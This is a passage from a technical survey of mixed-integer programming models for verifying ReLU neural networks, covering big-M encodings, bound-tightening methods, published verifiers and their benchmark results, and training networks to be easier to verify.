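Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write the same model differently. They split the pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, $v = y - s$ with $y, s \ge 0$. This equation alone does not determine $y$, because adding the same amount to $y$ and $s$ leaves it satisfied. A binary variable therefore forces one of the two to be zero. In the notation used here, that means

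$$y \le uz,\qquad s \le -l(1-z).$$

Each inequality is a fixed-charge constraint, and the two switches are opposite, so only one can be on at a time.

### The model of the whole network

To model a network, we write the four inequalities for every hidden neuron and use each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs. With $t$ numbering the layers, and with separate constants for each neuron $j$, the model is

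$$h^0 = x \in \mathcal{G},\qquad v^t = W^t h^{t-1} + b^t,$$

$$h^t_j \ge v^t_j,\quad h^t_j \ge 0,\quad h^t_j \le v^t_j - l^t_j(1 - z^t_j),\quad h^t_j \le u^t_j z^t_j,\quad z^t_j \in \{0,1\}$$

for $t = 1,\dots,L-1$, followed by the linear output layer $f(x) = W^L h^{L-1} + b^L$.

The pre-activations are only abbreviations for weighted sums, so we can substitute them out. The encoding of a network with $n$ inputs, $N$ hidden neurons and $K$ outputs then has $n + N + K$ continuous variables and at most $N$ binary ones. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and ten outputs, that is 1,144 continuous variables and at most 350 binary ones.

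Once we fix the input, the first layer's inequalities determine its outputs, these determine the second layer's, and so on. Every input in $\mathcal{G}$ therefore extends to a feasible solution, in which only the value of $z$ at a neuron with $v = 0$ can still vary. Fischetti and Jo point out that this is unusual, because even finding a feasible solution is hard in many other big-M models. A verifier can thus start from an input found by a gradient attack and let the solver improve on it. An arbitrary choice of the binary variables may not extend to a feasible solution, because there may be no input that produces that activation pattern.

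Several common network parts need no binary variables because they are linear at evaluation time. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so each output is a weighted sum with many zero weights. Average pooling replaces a group of values with their mean, and skip connections add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's values using a mean and a standard deviation. These depend on the other examples in the batch during training but are fixed at evaluation, which makes the operation linear, as Tjeng and colleagues note. Dropout is also linear at evaluation, since it disables random neurons only during training.

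### Max pooling, class choice and norms

Max pooling replaces a group of values $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with the largest. Tjeng and colleagues model $y = \max(x_1,\dots,x_m)$, with limits $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$, by a binary variable $a_j$ for each candidate:

$$y \ge x_j,\qquad y \le x_j + (1 - a_j)\Big(\max_{i \ne j} u_i - l_j\Big),\qquad \sum_j a_j = 1.$$

If $a_j = 1$, then $y = x_j$. If $a_j = 0$, the second inequality has no effect, since its right-hand side is at least as large as the upper limit of every other candidate. Some candidates can be dropped beforehand. For example, if $x_2$ lies between 1 and 3 and $x_3$ between 0 and 1, then $x_3$ can never exceed $x_2$ and needs no variable $a_3$. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead compute the maximum of four values in pairs, as $\max(\max(x_1, x_2), \max(x_3, x_4))$.

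A similar construction handles the choice among several wrong classes. Let $i$ be the correct class and give every wrong class $k$ a binary variable $c_k$. The largest margin is then the optimum of

$$\max\ r \quad\text{subject to}\quad r \le f_k(x) - f_i(x) + M_k(1 - c_k) \ \text{ for all } k \ne i,\qquad \sum_{k \ne i} c_k = 1,$$

with $M_k$ large enough to switch off the constraint for every class that the solver does not select. Lower limits on $r$ are unnecessary because the solver maximises it.

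Some questions concern softmax probabilities, not just the order of the scores. Cheng and colleagues consider inputs for which the network gives class $i$ at least $\alpha$ times the probability of any other class $k$. Softmax probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so taking logarithms turns this into the linear condition $f_i(x) \ge f_k(x) + \ln \alpha$.

The perturbation set is equally simple. The $\ell_\infty$ set is already a box. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes of all the pixels, and one extra variable per pixel makes it linear:

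$$-d_j \le x_j - \hat{x}_j \le d_j,\qquad \sum_j d_j \le \varepsilon.$$

To find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, we drop the limit $\varepsilon$ and minimise $\sum_j d_j$. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a single variable $d$ replaces all the $d_j$. The Euclidean norm needs a quadratic term, but none of these objectives needs binary variables.

### Four early systems

Cheng and colleagues sought a guarantee for every input that a network assigns to a class with confidence above a threshold $\alpha$, whereas most robustness checks concern one given input. They computed the smallest total change, in the $\ell_1$ norm, that can make at least two other classes as likely as the original one. Both the original and the changed input are unknown, so the integer program must encode the network twice. The solver CPLEX took at most 1.5 seconds for networks with 27 inputs and 15 hidden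 neurons, but 2,247 seconds for a highway-driving network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, even with heavy parallelisation. The larger cases were sometimes tractable only because a high $\alpha$ excluded all but the inputs classified with the most confidence.

The same paper also checks individual images of digits, which is closer to the margin problem. On a network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons, the plain model, which used the constant 10,000 everywhere, left seven of ten queries unsolved after an hour. Constants from interval arithmetic, a quick way of computing limits layer by layer, reduced this to six. The number fell to two with two additions to the model, a set of smaller integer programs that tightened the constants and an instruction to branch first on neurons in early layers, which influence all the later ones. But the additions slowed some queries, one from 261 seconds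 to 3,198 and several from under a second to more than 15.

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, stayed closest to the plain model. They asked whether a network can produce an output in a given set, which is a feasibility problem. Robustness is the special case where the set contains the outputs that favour a wrong class. They showed that this question can be written as a linear model of the network, and they passed that model directly to a standard solver. Their contribution was this general correspondence more than any change to the search.

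Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, computed the range of each network output over a polyhedron of inputs. Their tool, Sherlock, alternates between local search and calls to the solver Gurobi. In the local search, Sherlock solves a linear program over the region around the current input where the same neurons stay active, moves to the best point, and repeats until the output stops improving. It then uses Gurobi to search for an input whose output is higher by at least a small tolerance $\delta$. If one exists, local search resumes from there; otherwise, Sherlock has found the maximum to within $\delta$.

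They tried this on the digit classifier with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, allowing changes to a block of 5 by 10 pixels in one corner of an image of a 5. The score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, and no other score exceeded 5.71, so no such change can alter the answer. Computing a separate range for each score was enough here because the range for 5 did not overlap the others. If it had, the network could still have been robust, since two scores can rise and fall together, but only solving the margin problem would have shown whether it was.

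A later version, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, measures what the local search adds. On a single processor core, Gurobi alone was faster on the smaller networks, but Sherlock was faster on the six largest. On a network with 3,057 neurons, Sherlock took 67 minutes and Gurobi alone took 15 hours. On the largest, with 6,845 neurons, Sherlock took about three and a half minutes, while Gurobi alone ran out of time. Local search had already found the maximum there, and solving the LP relaxation was enough to prove this without branching.

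Fischetti and Jo looked for the smallest $\ell_1$ change that makes a network misread a digit in a prescribed way. A 0 had to become a 5, a 6 had to become a 1, and so on, with the wrong digit's activation at least 20% higher than any other. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. They ran CPLEX on a notebook computer with a limit of 300 seconds, on 100 instances for each network. They compared a basic model with one whose constants they had tightened in advance by solving smaller integer programs:

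| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Solved, basic | Mean time, basic | Solved, tightened | Mean time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

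The mean times count unsolved instances as 300 seconds and exclude tightening, which Fischetti and Jo needed to do only once per network. Even with tightened constants, slightly larger networks took an hour or more.

The number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty, and the reported times do not rank the four systems. Sherlock handled thousands of neurons while Fischetti and Jo's system failed on 70, but the networks in Sherlock's later tests had only two or three inputs. The neurons of such a network can usually combine into far fewer activation patterns than those of a network with 784 inputs. Fischetti and Jo also placed no limit on how far a pixel could move within its valid range, so few neurons would have been stable.

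### What carried over, and the first warning

These groups' new work was in the questions they asked, the local search and the treatment of the layers. None of them presented the ReLU encoding as a discovery. Cheng and colleagues call the big-M method well known. Dutta and colleagues describe their encoding as a standard trick and cite two optimisation textbooks for it. Fischetti and Jo say they cannot claim their model is new, because others had already used a similar model to count the linear pieces of a network.

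The constants received less attention at first. According to Tjeng and colleagues, only Fischetti and Jo used separate values for $l$ and $u$, while the other three systems used one symmetric constant, $M = \max(-l, u)$. The encoding is still correct with a symmetric constant, but its relaxation is weaker. Suppose a pre-activation $v$ lies between −1 and 9. At $v = 0$ the true output is 0. The relaxation with separate constants allows outputs up to 0.9, while the one with $M = 9$ allows outputs up to 4.5. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, concluded that the efficiency of the formulation depends heavily on how tight the bounds $l$ and $u$ are.

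The model has a second weakness, even when its constants are as tight as possible. It is ideal when $v$ is a single bounded variable, but in a network $v$ is a weighted sum of many inputs, and Anderson and colleagues show that the model is then not even sharp. The four inequalities depend on the inputs only through $v$, so the relaxation allows the same outputs for all inputs with the same weighted sum. But the convex hull allows only the true output at a corner of the input box, because no average of other points in the box can equal a corner. The relaxation allows larger outputs at every corner where $v$ lies strictly between $l$ and $u$, and such corners exist whenever at least two inputs have non-zero weights.

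Balas's theorem still holds for such a neuron, but its formulation requires a separate copy of every input for each of the two segments. The big-M model copies only the inputs' weighted sum, so it is small but loses the theorem's guarantee.

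## Computing the constants: bound tightening since 2017

Every big-M constraint in the model of a ReLU network needs a lower bound $l$ or an upper bound $u$ on some neuron's pre-activation. The tightest valid bounds are the minimum and maximum of the pre-activation over the perturbation set. Finding either one is the same kind of problem as the margin problem, but on the part of the network before the neuron. Computing exact bounds for $N$ neurons could therefore require solving $2N$ hard problems before starting on the margin problem itself.

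The constants in each layer also depend on those in earlier layers, because the range of a pre-activation depends on what the previous layer can output. If the limits in one layer are too wide, the limits computed from them in the next layer are usually too wide as well, and the error grows with depth. Bound tightening narrows these limits before or during the main solve.

### Intervals, linear programs and integer programs

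Interval arithmetic is the cheapest method. Suppose the outputs $h_k$ of the previous layer lie between $\underline{h}_k$ and $\overline{h}_k$. The largest value of a weighted sum takes each output at its upper limit where the weight is positive and at its lower limit where the weight is negative:

$$u_j = b_j + \sum_{k:\,w_{jk}>0} w_{jk}\,\overline{h}_k + \sum_{k:\,w_{jk}<0} w_{jk}\,\underline{h}_k.$$

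Swapping the two kinds of limit gives $l_j$. The whole calculation costs a few matrix multiplications per layer. It is exact for the first hidden layer when the perturbation set is a box, because the pixels can then vary independently. The outputs of a hidden layer cannot, since they all depend on the same input, and *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) traces the looseness of interval bounds to these ignored dependencies. The formula also shows how the error accumulates. Subtracting $l_j$ from $u_j$ gives

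$$u_j - l_j = \sum_k |w_{jk}|\,(\overline{h}_k - \underline{h}_k),$$

so if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5, the computed ranges can grow fivefold with every layer, even if the true ranges hardly grow at all.

LP-based tightening keeps some of the dependencies and works through the layers in order. For a neuron in layer $t$, it takes the big-M model of all earlier layers with the constants found so far, drops the integrality requirement, and maximises and minimises the neuron's pre-activation. The two optimal values become the neuron's new constants, which strengthen the linear programs for later layers. Neurons in the same layer do not affect one another, so they can be processed in parallel. The method solves two linear programs per neuron, each containing all earlier layers, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*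 (2026) describes this as scaling badly for deep and large networks.

A network with one input shows the difference. Let $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$y_1 = \max(0, x),\qquad y_2 = \max(0, -x),\qquad v = y_1 + y_2 - 1.5,$$

where $v$ is the pre-activation of a neuron in the next layer. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives $v \le 1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The neuron appears to be unstable, meaning that it could be active for some inputs and inactive for others, and it needs a binary variable.

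In the linear program, the big-M constraints for $y_1$ include $y_1 \le x + 1 - z_1$ and $y_1 \le z_1$. Adding them eliminates $z_1$ and gives $2y_1 \le 1 + x$. Similarly, $2y_2 \le 1 - x$. Adding these gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, so $v \le -0.5$. The neuron is therefore inactive for every input, so its output can be fixed at 0 and its binary variable removed. The interval bound was too loose to show this because it allowed $y_1$ and $y_2$ to both equal 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once.

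Linear programming bounds can also be too loose to prove that a neuron is stable. With a third neuron, $y_3 = \max(0, x + 0.5)$, the pre-activation $y_1 - y_3 - 0.1$ has a true maximum of −0.1, because $y_3$ is never smaller than $y_1$. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.9, and the linear program gives 0.15 because it allows $y_1 = 0.25$ and $y_3 = 0$ at $x = -0.5$. Only a method that keeps the binary variables can prove that this neuron is stable.

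MIP-based tightening solves the same two problems per neuron with the integrality requirement in place, and gives exact limits if every solve finishes. The worst-case time is exponential in the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers. However, a solve that stops early still gives a valid limit, because the solver's dual bound is valid at every moment. Tjeng and colleagues point this out in response to Cheng and colleagues, who had asserted the opposite.

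### Progressive tightening

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake designed their verifier to tighten a neuron's limits only while the neuron's state is unknown. Once a neuron is known to be inactive, it makes no difference whether its upper limit is −0.5 or −3. The verifier therefore starts with interval arithmetic for every neuron. If that leaves the sign open, it solves the linear program for the upper limit, and it solves the one for the lower limit only if the upper limit is still positive. They call this progressive tightening. The verifier also drops a wrong class from the model if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class, since it can then never win.

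To measure the effect of each idea, they removed one at a time and verified a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1:

| Version | Computing limits | Final solve | Mean total | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0 |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0 |
| Limits not restricted to the perturbation set | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
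| One symmetric constant per neuron | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 4,598.15 s | 1,279.06 | 3% |

Progressive tightening halves the time without changing the search tree, because it skips only work that could not improve the model. The third row excludes the one-off hour of preparation, which would add about a third of a second per image for a test set of 10,000 images.

The last row uses a single symmetric constant for each neuron, as three of the four earlier integer programming systems did, which makes verification about 1,300 times slower. Almost all of that time goes into computing the limits, because the weaker constants are also used in the linear programs that compute the limits of later layers. The code for those three systems was not public, so the table gives only an indirect estimate of how much slower they would have been.

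With this verifier, Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact adversarial error of a digit classifier for the first time. The adversarial error is the share of test images that some allowed perturbation causes the network to misclassify, including those it gets wrong to begin with. A gradient attack gives a lower limit on this share and an incomplete verifier an upper one. For four networks of the same design, each trained for a different ε, the exact values lie between the two:

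| ε | Error without perturbation | Found by gradient attack | Exact adversarial error | Best earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.1, the verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and certified the rest. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The attack missed more counterexamples at larger ε, mostly for images whose nearest counterexample lay close to the permitted distance.

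These results relied on Gurobi. With open-source solvers, the verifier could only narrow the error at ε = 0.1 to between 4.30% and 4.82% (Cbc) or between 3.50% and 7.30% (GLPK).

The largest network in the study was a residual network (one with skip connections) with 107,496 ReLUs, which classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At ε = 8/255 the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, which put the adversarial error between 77.29% and 77.60%. No complete verifier had handled a network of this size before. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the images without any perturbation, and for those the original photograph is already a counterexample.

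### Why unstable neurons matter more than network size

A network of 107,496 ReLUs was within reach because nearly all of them were stable. On an average image, Tjeng and colleagues proved that 96,122 were always active and 9,468 always inactive, which left 1,906 possibly unstable. Only those 1,906 needed binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages for networks with very different sizes and training methods:

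| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Wrong classes ruled out in advance | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, LP-based training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, LP-based training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 s |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 s |
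| One layer of 500, semidefinite training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 s |

All five networks classify digits and are verified at ε = 0.1. Adversarial training fits the network to images that an attack has altered, while the LP-based and semidefinite methods minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, obtained from a relaxation. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other and has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons. The network that takes longest to verify has only 500 ReLUs.

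The number of unstable neurons is only a rough guide to solving time. The residual network had more of them than any other network in the table, but took 15 seconds per image on average. Its bounds ruled out an average of 6.94 of the nine wrong classes in advance, and most of its images were misclassified from the start.

Stability also depends on ε. In the small network with LP-based training, the number of unstable neurons rose abruptly once perturbations exceeded 0.102, just above the size used in training. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that robust training pushes neurons to be stable near each image but lets them differ between images, so the network can still tell the digits apart.

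### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can also be used to influence stability deliberately. Tjeng and colleagues had tried a crude version of this on the slowest network in the table, setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. Because fewer solves timed out, the proven upper limit on the adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

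Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, made this systematic. They first encouraged sparse weights, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights during training and by deleting weights below 0.001 afterwards. Sparse weights make the linear programs smaller. They then removed every ReLU that was active, or inactive, on fewer than 10% of the training images, replacing it with a linear function. Their last step was a penalty for instability, which they call RS Loss. For each neuron it adds

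$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u)$$

to the quantity that training minimises. The product $l\,u$ is negative for an unstable neuron and positive when both limits have the same sign, so the penalty pushes the limits towards the same side of zero.

The effects on a digit classifier at ε = 0.1 were as follows, each row adding one measure to those above it:

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Mean solve time |
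|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Deleting small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Removing one-sided ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| RS Loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The time limit is an hour per image in the first row, which covers 100 images, and 120 seconds in the other rows. Most of the gain comes from sparsity. RS Loss speeds up the final solve by another factor of 13, but the solve times exclude the four to ten seconds needed to build each model, so the saving in total time is much smaller.

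Training requires the limits $l$ and $u$ at every step, and computing them with linear programs would take too long. Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which overcounts unstable neurons but never misses one. They improve it by substituting the formulas of neurons already known to be active. For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let two neurons have pre-activations $2 + x$ and $2 - x$. Both are always active, and they sum to 4. Interval arithmetic alone bounds the sum between 3 and 5, but after substitution the $x$ terms cancel. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, substitution reduced the overcount from 128.5% to less than 36.8%.

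A stronger penalty lowers test accuracy. With a higher weight on RS Loss, a digit classifier had 16% as many unstable neurons and took one sixty-fifth of the time to verify, but it lost a percentage point of test accuracy. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but the share that withstood a gradient attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The penalty made more of the network's robustness provable, but the network was probably less robust overall. Xiao and colleagues also list a competing network, trained for an incomplete verifier, with 35.20% of images certified at a slightly smaller ε and a test accuracy of 54.20%.

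*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) continued in this direction by rewarding neurons for keeping the same state across the neighbourhood of each training input. It reports that the resulting networks stay easy to verify as the perturbations grow. Such methods help only those who can still change the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) looks for stable neurons in the network as given, and repeats this during the search. A neuron that is unstable on the whole perturbation set may be stable on the part that remains once the verifier has fixed the states of other neurons.

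### When tightening pays for itself

Tighter bounds shorten the final solve but take time to compute. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, a study of networks embedded in process optimisation, compared methods ranging from fast propagation to exact integer programs and found that none was best in general. Grimstad and Andersson, who wrote the paper, were surprised that MIP-based tightening did quite well on the harder problems.

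In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 digit classifiers and compared LP bounds with MIP bounds, allowing up to an hour for each bound. The two were very similar overall, but the difference grew exponentially with depth. In the worst case, a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MIP bound.

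Badilla and colleagues then used the limits in verification problems with ten images for each of four architectures. MIP limits led to the most problems solved to optimality within an hour. But LP limits did better overall when problems with a gap of up to 1% between the solver's two bounds also counted as solved. LP limits beat MIP limits on networks with two layers of 800 neurons, despite taking much less computation. MIP limits were best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP limits as a rule of thumb, and suggest a hybrid that uses the least computationally demanding method in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and integer programs in the deepest layers.

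Their fastest method computes one symmetric bound for a whole layer from the largest bound in the layer before. It did well on shallow networks, even though it is cruder than interval arithmetic. The comparison favours the slower methods because it leaves out the time spent on tightening. Leaving out that time is reasonable if many problems share the same bounds, but robustness checks of different images need new bounds for each image to take advantage of the small perturbation set.

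*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) argues that the effort of solving integer programs to tighten bounds soon outweighs the later savings, so it uses only LP-based tightening.

### Integer programs on part of the network

A method can also save time by modelling fewer of the earlier layers. Interval arithmetic uses only the layer immediately before the neuron, while LP and MIP tightening normally use all the preceding layers. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, keep the binary variables but model only a window of recent layers. With a window of two, they compute the limits of layer 3 from a model that starts at the outputs of layer 1, which can vary freely within the limits already found. The window then moves forward by one layer. Each solve stops once it has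 settled the sign, as in progressive tightening, or after 30 seconds.

They tested this on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, from the library of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. They compared it with integer programs over the whole network, interval arithmetic, and two methods of bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN, which pass linear bounds through the layers without an LP solver. In each case Gurobi then solved the final problem, with 20 minutes allowed in total:

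| Source of the limits | Unstable neurons | Mean width of range | Tightening | Final solve | Verified, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 3.5 s | 709 s | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 3.5 s | 346 s | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 4.9 s | 341 s | 61 |
| Integer programs, all layers | 102 | 12.9 | 121 s | 81 s | 79 |
| Integer programs, rolling window | 102 | 12.4 | 90 s | 65 s | 80 |

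The average interval is more than 150 times as wide as the range that integer programs could prove, because looseness accumulates across the three to seven layers of these networks. The window gave slightly tighter bounds than the full model only because more of its smaller problems finished within 30 seconds. Without a time limit, it could never give tighter ones. The full model still produced the better LP relaxation of the final problem, with an average bound of −0.64 against −24.77, where anything above zero completes a proof. The window must also be long enough. On one hard instance, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full model. Zhao and colleagues solved that instance within five minutes, although no complete verifier in the competition had solved it.

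These times come from a cluster on which the tightening could use 512 processor threads, so 90 seconds may equal up to 13 hours on a single thread. This partly explains why Zhao and colleagues favour integer programs and the 2025 analysis does not. Even in Zhao and colleagues' results, the faster methods did better on easy instances, verifying more instances when little time was available.

### Graph networks and controllers

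The structure of some networks gives tighter bounds with almost no extra computation. A message-passing network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule, and updates the values at each node with a weighted sum over its neighbours. An attacker may add or remove edges up to a fixed budget. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents each possible edge by a binary variable. Plain interval arithmetic allows any set of nodes to be the neighbours. The paper's static tightening starts from the actual neighbours and makes only as many changes as the budget allows, choosing those that move the sum furthest. Its aggressive tightening repeats this at every node of the search tree, using the edges the solver has already fixed and the budget that remains. In a small example, static tightening shrinks the range from $[-9,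 9]$ to $[-4, 9]$, and aggressive tightening shrinks it further to $[-1, 4]$.

On 5,915 problems from the ENZYMES benchmark, static tightening cut the average time of the open-source solver SCIP from 606 to 231 seconds and raised the number of problems solved within two hours from 5,579 to 5,831. Aggressive tightening was slightly slower overall, at 246 seconds, but it helped on harder proofs, reducing the average for the 44 robust graphs in a second benchmark, MUTAG, from 336 to 238 seconds.

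Static tightening raised Gurobi's average time on the MUTAG benchmark from 35 to 60 seconds. Most MUTAG graphs are not robust, and tighter limits improve the dual bound, which does little to help find a counterexample. Hojny and colleagues also tried LP-based tightening on robust graphs. It gave tighter limits than their static method but did not make the solver faster.

Verifying a network that controls a physical system may involve many time steps, with the network's output at one step affecting its input at the next. The model then contains a copy of the network for every step, and looseness in the bounds accumulates across time steps as well as layers. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compare tightening strategies for this setting and conclude that tightening before the main solve only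 partly relieves the scaling problem.

### Solving the linear programs faster

In 2026, LP-based tightening was still a standard preparation for big-M models, and its running time was still the main complaint. *DCEmbed* (2026), which uses it as a baseline for optimisation over networks, notes that the tightening can take substantial time even when each solve is limited to a tenth of a second.

The linear programs for one layer differ only in their objectives, so a computer can solve many of them in parallel. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) does this with first-order methods, which rely on repeated matrix multiplication and quickly reach an approximate solution. On a set of network verification problems, this approach tightened the bounds 25.7 times faster on average than an implementation using Gurobi's dual simplex method.

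A rough solution is risky because a bound that is even slightly too tight could exclude a real counterexample and produce a false certificate. The method therefore takes its bounds from the dual problem, where any feasible point gives a valid bound, even if it is not optimal. It checks dual feasibility to within $10^{-8}$, loosens each bound by a small safety margin, and replaces an old bound only if the new one improves on it by more than $10^{-4}$.

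## The strongest formulation of a single neuron, 2018 to 2020

The big-M model is ideal for a neuron with a single bounded input, but its relaxation is too loose for a neuron with several. In *Strong convex relaxations and mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) gave the tightest possible formulation of one ReLU whose inputs range over a box, using the same variables as the big-M model. The number of inequalities doubles with each additional input, so a solver has to generate them as needed.

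### Where the big-M relaxation is loose

Take a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the pre-activation $v = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, which ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. Its big-M constraints are

$$y \ge x_1 + x_2 - 1.5,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le x_1 + x_2 - 1.5z,\qquad y \le 0.5z.$$

At $x = (1, 0)$ the pre-activation is −0.5, so the true output is 0. But the relaxation also allows $y = 0.25$, because both upper limits equal 0.25 when $z = 0.5$. Anderson and colleagues use this point to show that the model is not sharp. Since (1, 0) is a corner of the square, the convex hull allows only the true output there.

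Eliminating $z$ shows how the two sets differ elsewhere. The relaxation's two upper limits on $y$ meet at $z = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, so it requires only $y \le (x_1 + x_2)/4$. The convex hull requires both $y \le x_1/2$ and $y \le x_2/2$. The relaxation thus caps the output at the average of the hull's two limits rather than the smaller one, and the caps agree only when $x_1 = x_2$. The relaxation's volume is 57% larger than the hull's.

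The error can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. Suppose a neuron has an even number $n$ of inputs, each between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, and its pre-activation is their sum. At the corner $(\gamma, -\gamma, \dots, \gamma, -\gamma)$ the sum is 0 and so is the output. The pre-activation has bounds $-\gamma n$ and $\gamma n$, so at the same corner the relaxation allows an output of $\gamma n/2$ with $z = 1/2$. For a neuron with 784 pixel inputs, weights of 1 or −1, and perturbations of up to 0.1, the error can reach 39.2.

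The convex hull also allows an output of $\gamma n/2$ at the centre of the same box, because this point is the average of the corner where every input is $\gamma$, with output $\gamma n$, and the opposite corner, with output 0. The pre-activation is zero at both the centre and the alternating corner, so the big-M constraints allow the same outputs at both, which makes them weakest near the boundary of the box.

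### An exact model with copied inputs

Balas's theorem on unions of polyhedra repairs the model at the price of more variables. The graph of the neuron consists of two polytopes, one containing the inputs with $v \le 0$ and output 0, the other the inputs with $v \ge 0$ and output $v$. Let $w$ be the neuron's weights and $b$ its bias, and let input $i$ range from $\underline{x}_i$ to $\overline{x}_i$. With a copy of the inputs for each polytope, the model is

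$$x = x^0 + x^1,\qquad w \cdot x^0 + b(1-z) \le 0,\qquad y = w \cdot x^1 + bz \ge 0,$$

$$\underline{x}(1-z) \le x^0 \le \overline{x}(1-z),\qquad \underline{x}z \le x^1 \le \overline{x}z,\qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

This is the multiple-choice model for a piecewise linear function of many variables, and it is ideal. In the two-input example, it excludes the false output at (1, 0). The copies of $x_1$ can be at most $1-z$ and $z$, and they must add up to 1, so $x_1^1 = z$. Both copies of $x_2$ are zero. The output $y = z - 1.5z = -0.5z$ must be non-negative, so $z = 0$ and $y = 0$.

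Since $x^1 = x - x^0$, each neuron needs only one new copy of its inputs. Even so, the number of variables grows with the number of connections, not the number of neurons. The big-M model of the digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons has 1,144 continuous variables. If every neuron is unstable, the copies add

$$784 \cdot 200 + 200 \cdot 100 + 100 \cdot 50 = 181{,}800$$

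more, each with four inequalities that tie it to a binary variable. Anderson and colleagues suggest that degeneracy is another reason why such models often disappoint in branch and bound. It means that many constraints meet at the same corner, so the simplex method can take steps that do not improve the objective.

### Eliminating the copies

The same strength is available without the copies. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the smallest and largest values of $w_i x_i$ on the box, so that $l = b + \sum_i p_i$ and $u = b + \sum_i q_i$. Let $s_i = w_i x_i^1$ be the contribution of input $i$ to the output. Then $y = bz + \sum_i s_i$, and the limits on the two copies become

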